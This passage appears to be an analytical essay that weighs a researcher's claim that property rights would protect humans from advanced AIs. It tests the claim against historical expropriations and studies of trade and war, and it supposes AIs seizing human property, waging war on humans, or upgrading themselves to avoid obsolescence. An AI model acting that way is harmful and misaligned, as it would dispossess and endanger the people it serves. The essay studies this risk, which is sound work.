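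The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, as he said on AXRP. Hernán Cortés granted the emperor Moctezuma's daughter Isabel the town of Tacuba and its tribute, and some of Moctezuma's descendants drew pensions from Mexican governments until the 1930s. Most people did far worse. In *The Aztecs Under Spanish Rule* (1964), the historian Charles Gibson estimated that the population of the Valley of Mexico fell from about 1.5 million before the conquest to 70,000 by the middle of the seventeenth century. Disease caused most of the decline, and Spanish estates absorbed much of the land. Tlaxcala, a city Assadi mentions because it kept some of its land, had fought on the Spanish side.

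The Spaniards kept local nobles because the nobles could collect tribute and keep order. According to Assadi, the Mongols planned to kill the farmers of conquered China and turn the country into pasture until an adviser pointed out that they could tax the farmers instead. Both conquerors spared people who were useful to them, so AIs would need some other reason to spare humans whose work is worthless to them.

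Assadi considers Tasmania the closest historical case to what people fear from AI. British settlers arrived in 1803 and had taken the island within about thirty years. Several hundred Aboriginal Tasmanians and more than 200 colonists died in the fighting. The colonial government then moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died. Assadi calls the Tasmanians basically extinct, but thousands of people today trace their descent to them. Assadi also says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. But the historian Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that the Tasmanians left under a negotiated agreement, which the government then broke. If Reynolds is right, Tasmania is a worse precedent for human owners than Assadi's account suggests, because the weaker side could make a bargain but couldn't enforce it.

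The Cherokees are an even harder case for his proposal, because they had done much of what he wants humans and AIs to do. They had adopted American farming and a written constitution, and they took their disputes to American courts. In 1832 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but no one would enforce the ruling. Georgia barred Cherokees from testifying against white people and distributed their land to white settlers by lottery. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokees west. About 16,000 people made the journey, and by a common estimate 4,000 died.

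Assadi thinks the removal was irrational even for the United States, because it taught other tribes that American promises were worthless. He prefers Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, which he describes as a semi-coerced sale. The Cherokees would have learned modern farming and given up all but perhaps a tenth of their land. He calls this economically rational, though unjust. If AIs followed the same policy with Ruth, she would keep one of her ten shares.

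Other owners don't seem to have been very frightened by the removals. In *Unworthy Republic* (2020), the historian Claudio Saunt describes how northern investors financed purchases of land taken from native peoples in the South. White buyers were confident that a rule based on race would never apply to them, so p was low for them. Assadi blames racism and weak policing for Andrew Jackson's policy, and says the usual argument for AI risk doesn't assume that AIs would hate us. But investors could profit from the removal without hating the Cherokees.

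British India is better evidence for Assadi. Pre-colonial rulers such as the Nizam of Hyderabad kept their titles and much of their land under British rule. In the 1840s and 1850s the British annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir. Some of the dispossessed joined the rebellion of 1857, and the next year the Crown promised to respect the remaining princes' rights. This is roughly what the convention argument predicts, since the seizures alarmed other owners and the stronger party stopped.

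India's treatment of its princes is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to secure a permanent income from AIs by settling early. The Indian army took the princely state of Hyderabad in 1948. India's constitution promised the princes annual payments in return for the states they had given up. In 1971, when the princes had little left to bargain with, parliament amended the constitution to end the payments.

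Assadi's main evidence that expropriation is ruinous is War Communism, the Soviet policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the state nationalised industry and seized grain. He said on AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR* gives similar figures: from 1913 to 1921, the output of large-scale industry fell by 79%, of all industry by 69% and of farms by 40%. But Russia also fought a world war and a civil war in those years, and historians disagree about how much of the collapse the policy caused.

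The Soviet state restored some property rights to people whose work it needed. In 1921 Lenin let peasants sell their surplus grain and allowed small private businesses. Output had largely recovered by about 1927, even though the old landlords and the owners of the big factories never got their property back.

Japan's land reform after 1945 is a clearer test, because the owners who lost most were landlords who lived on rent. Under American occupation, the government bought more than a third of the country's farmland and sold it to the tenants. Inflation soon made the payments to landlords almost worthless. Other owners kept investing, and Japan had one of the fastest-growing economies in the world over the next two decades. People who live on dividends while AIs do the work would be in much the same position as these landlords. Assadi says that expropriating such people would threaten everyone's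 property, but Japan's land reform did not have that effect.

### Pensioners and disabled people

Rich countries support many people who can't defend themselves or earn a living. Public pensions alone cost the average rich country about 8% of national income. Trammell and Ho explain part of this support in terms much like Assadi's. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect act against him, because their taxes fund the legal system that makes him pay. They keep paying because the same would happen to them if they stopped. Trammell and Ho add that one could reasonably want a stronger guarantee than one that depends on the wealthy continuing to cooperate.

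Pensioners are also protected by their votes, their children, and younger citizens who expect to grow old themselves. In Nazi Germany, family ties and the fear of being next gave disabled people only limited protection. Between January 1940 and August 1941, the government murdered about 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers, although many of their relatives protested. In August 1941, Bishop Clemens von Galen warned in a sermon that the same reasoning would condemn wounded soldiers and everyone who grew old. This fear had some effect, and Hitler halted the gassings later that month, but doctors went on killing patients by starvation and drugs.

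The cases differ in ways that matter for AI:

| Owners | Under the same courts as the stronger side? | Gap in power | Could the stronger side expect to be next? | Family ties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aztec nobles | Only after the conquest | Moderate | No | Some, by marriage | Some kept land and titles |
| Tasmanians | In name only | Very large | No | Few | Lost everything |
| Cherokees | Partly | Large | No | Some | Lost their homeland |
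| Indian princes under Britain | Partly, by treaty | Large | No, but other princes could | Few | Most kept their states |
| Russian landlords | Yes | Large after 1917 | Hardly | Some | Lost everything |
| Japanese landlords | Yes | Large | Hardly | Some | Kept small plots |
| Pensioners today | Yes | Moderate, since they vote | Yes | Many | Keep their income |

Assadi's argument relies heavily on shared courts. He notes that the Tasmanians and the British didn't begin in the same property system, whereas humans and AIs could. But Russian and Japanese landlords lost their land to people who had lived under the same law, and the Cherokees lost theirs despite winning in the Supreme Court. A shared legal system may be necessary to protect weak owners, but these cases suggest it isn't enough.

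The gap in power between humans and AIs might start small and end up larger than any in the table. Assadi accepts this, but expects that humans and AIs will have long shared a property system by then. He also notes that weak groups can inflict heavy losses on those who seize their property, as insurgents often do. Filan adds that as AIs' possessions become more valuable, humans will have more to destroy, unless AIs also become much better at guarding them.

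The best explanation in the table for why pensioners have fared well is that the strong could expect to become pensioners themselves. This applies to AIs only if they expect to become obsolete and live off their savings. Assadi speculated that AIs might even want to retire, but he didn't want his argument to depend on this, and a company that builds an AI to work has little reason to make it want to retire. AIs could also avoid obsolescence by upgrading themselves. Assadi asks why humans couldn't upgrade too. That may be possible, but it is probably harder because the human brain wasn't designed to be upgraded.

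Of the reasons people respect each other's property rights, family ties apply least to AIs, which have no human relatives. Developers could try to train AIs to care about people in a similar way, but then the AIs' values would be protecting people, and the law would matter less.

Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose their property in them. He thinks that if humans denied AIs all rights and eventually lost a war, humans might end up somewhat like the Cherokees, left with something, but less than they were owed. This forecast is plausible and much gloomier than the phrase "secure property rights" suggests.

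Seven hand-picked cases can't settle much, since a different selection might give a different impression. Historians could instead take every large land reform since 1900 and compare how investment changed where the dispossessed owners had worked their land and where they had only collected rent. If investment fell equally in both groups, that would strongly support Assadi. If it fell mainly where working owners lost their land, people who expect to live on dividends would have reason to worry, because their position resembles that of the owners who only collected rent.

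### Whether trade keeps the peace

Salib and Goldstein's case depends on trade making war unattractive. Most studies of human trade find that it does, but they disagree on details that matter for AI. In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), the economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig examined conflicts between 1950 and 2000. They found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded more with the rest of the world, because they could then replace what the other sold them.

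AIs that trade mostly with each other would be like the second kind of country. Suppose an AI buys $10 million of goods and services a year, $4 million of it from humans. A war with humans would disrupt 40% of its supplies. If its purchases from other AIs grow until humans supply 1% of the total, trade gives it much less reason to avoid a war, even if it still buys $4 million a year from humans.

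Assadi thinks many wars happen because leaders make stupid decisions or want bad things, and he gives both world wars as examples. He may be right, but then trade would be a weak safeguard against AIs that also make mistakes or have bad goals. The political scientist Dale Copeland sees such wars as more calculated. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he argues that trade keeps the peace while leaders expect it to continue, and that dependence becomes dangerous when they expect it to end. For example, Japan attacked the United States in 1941, months after the United States, its main oil supplier, stopped selling it oil.

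AIs that expected human labour to become worthless would have little future trade to lose by violating human property rights. They could form that expectation years before it came true, while people still had jobs.
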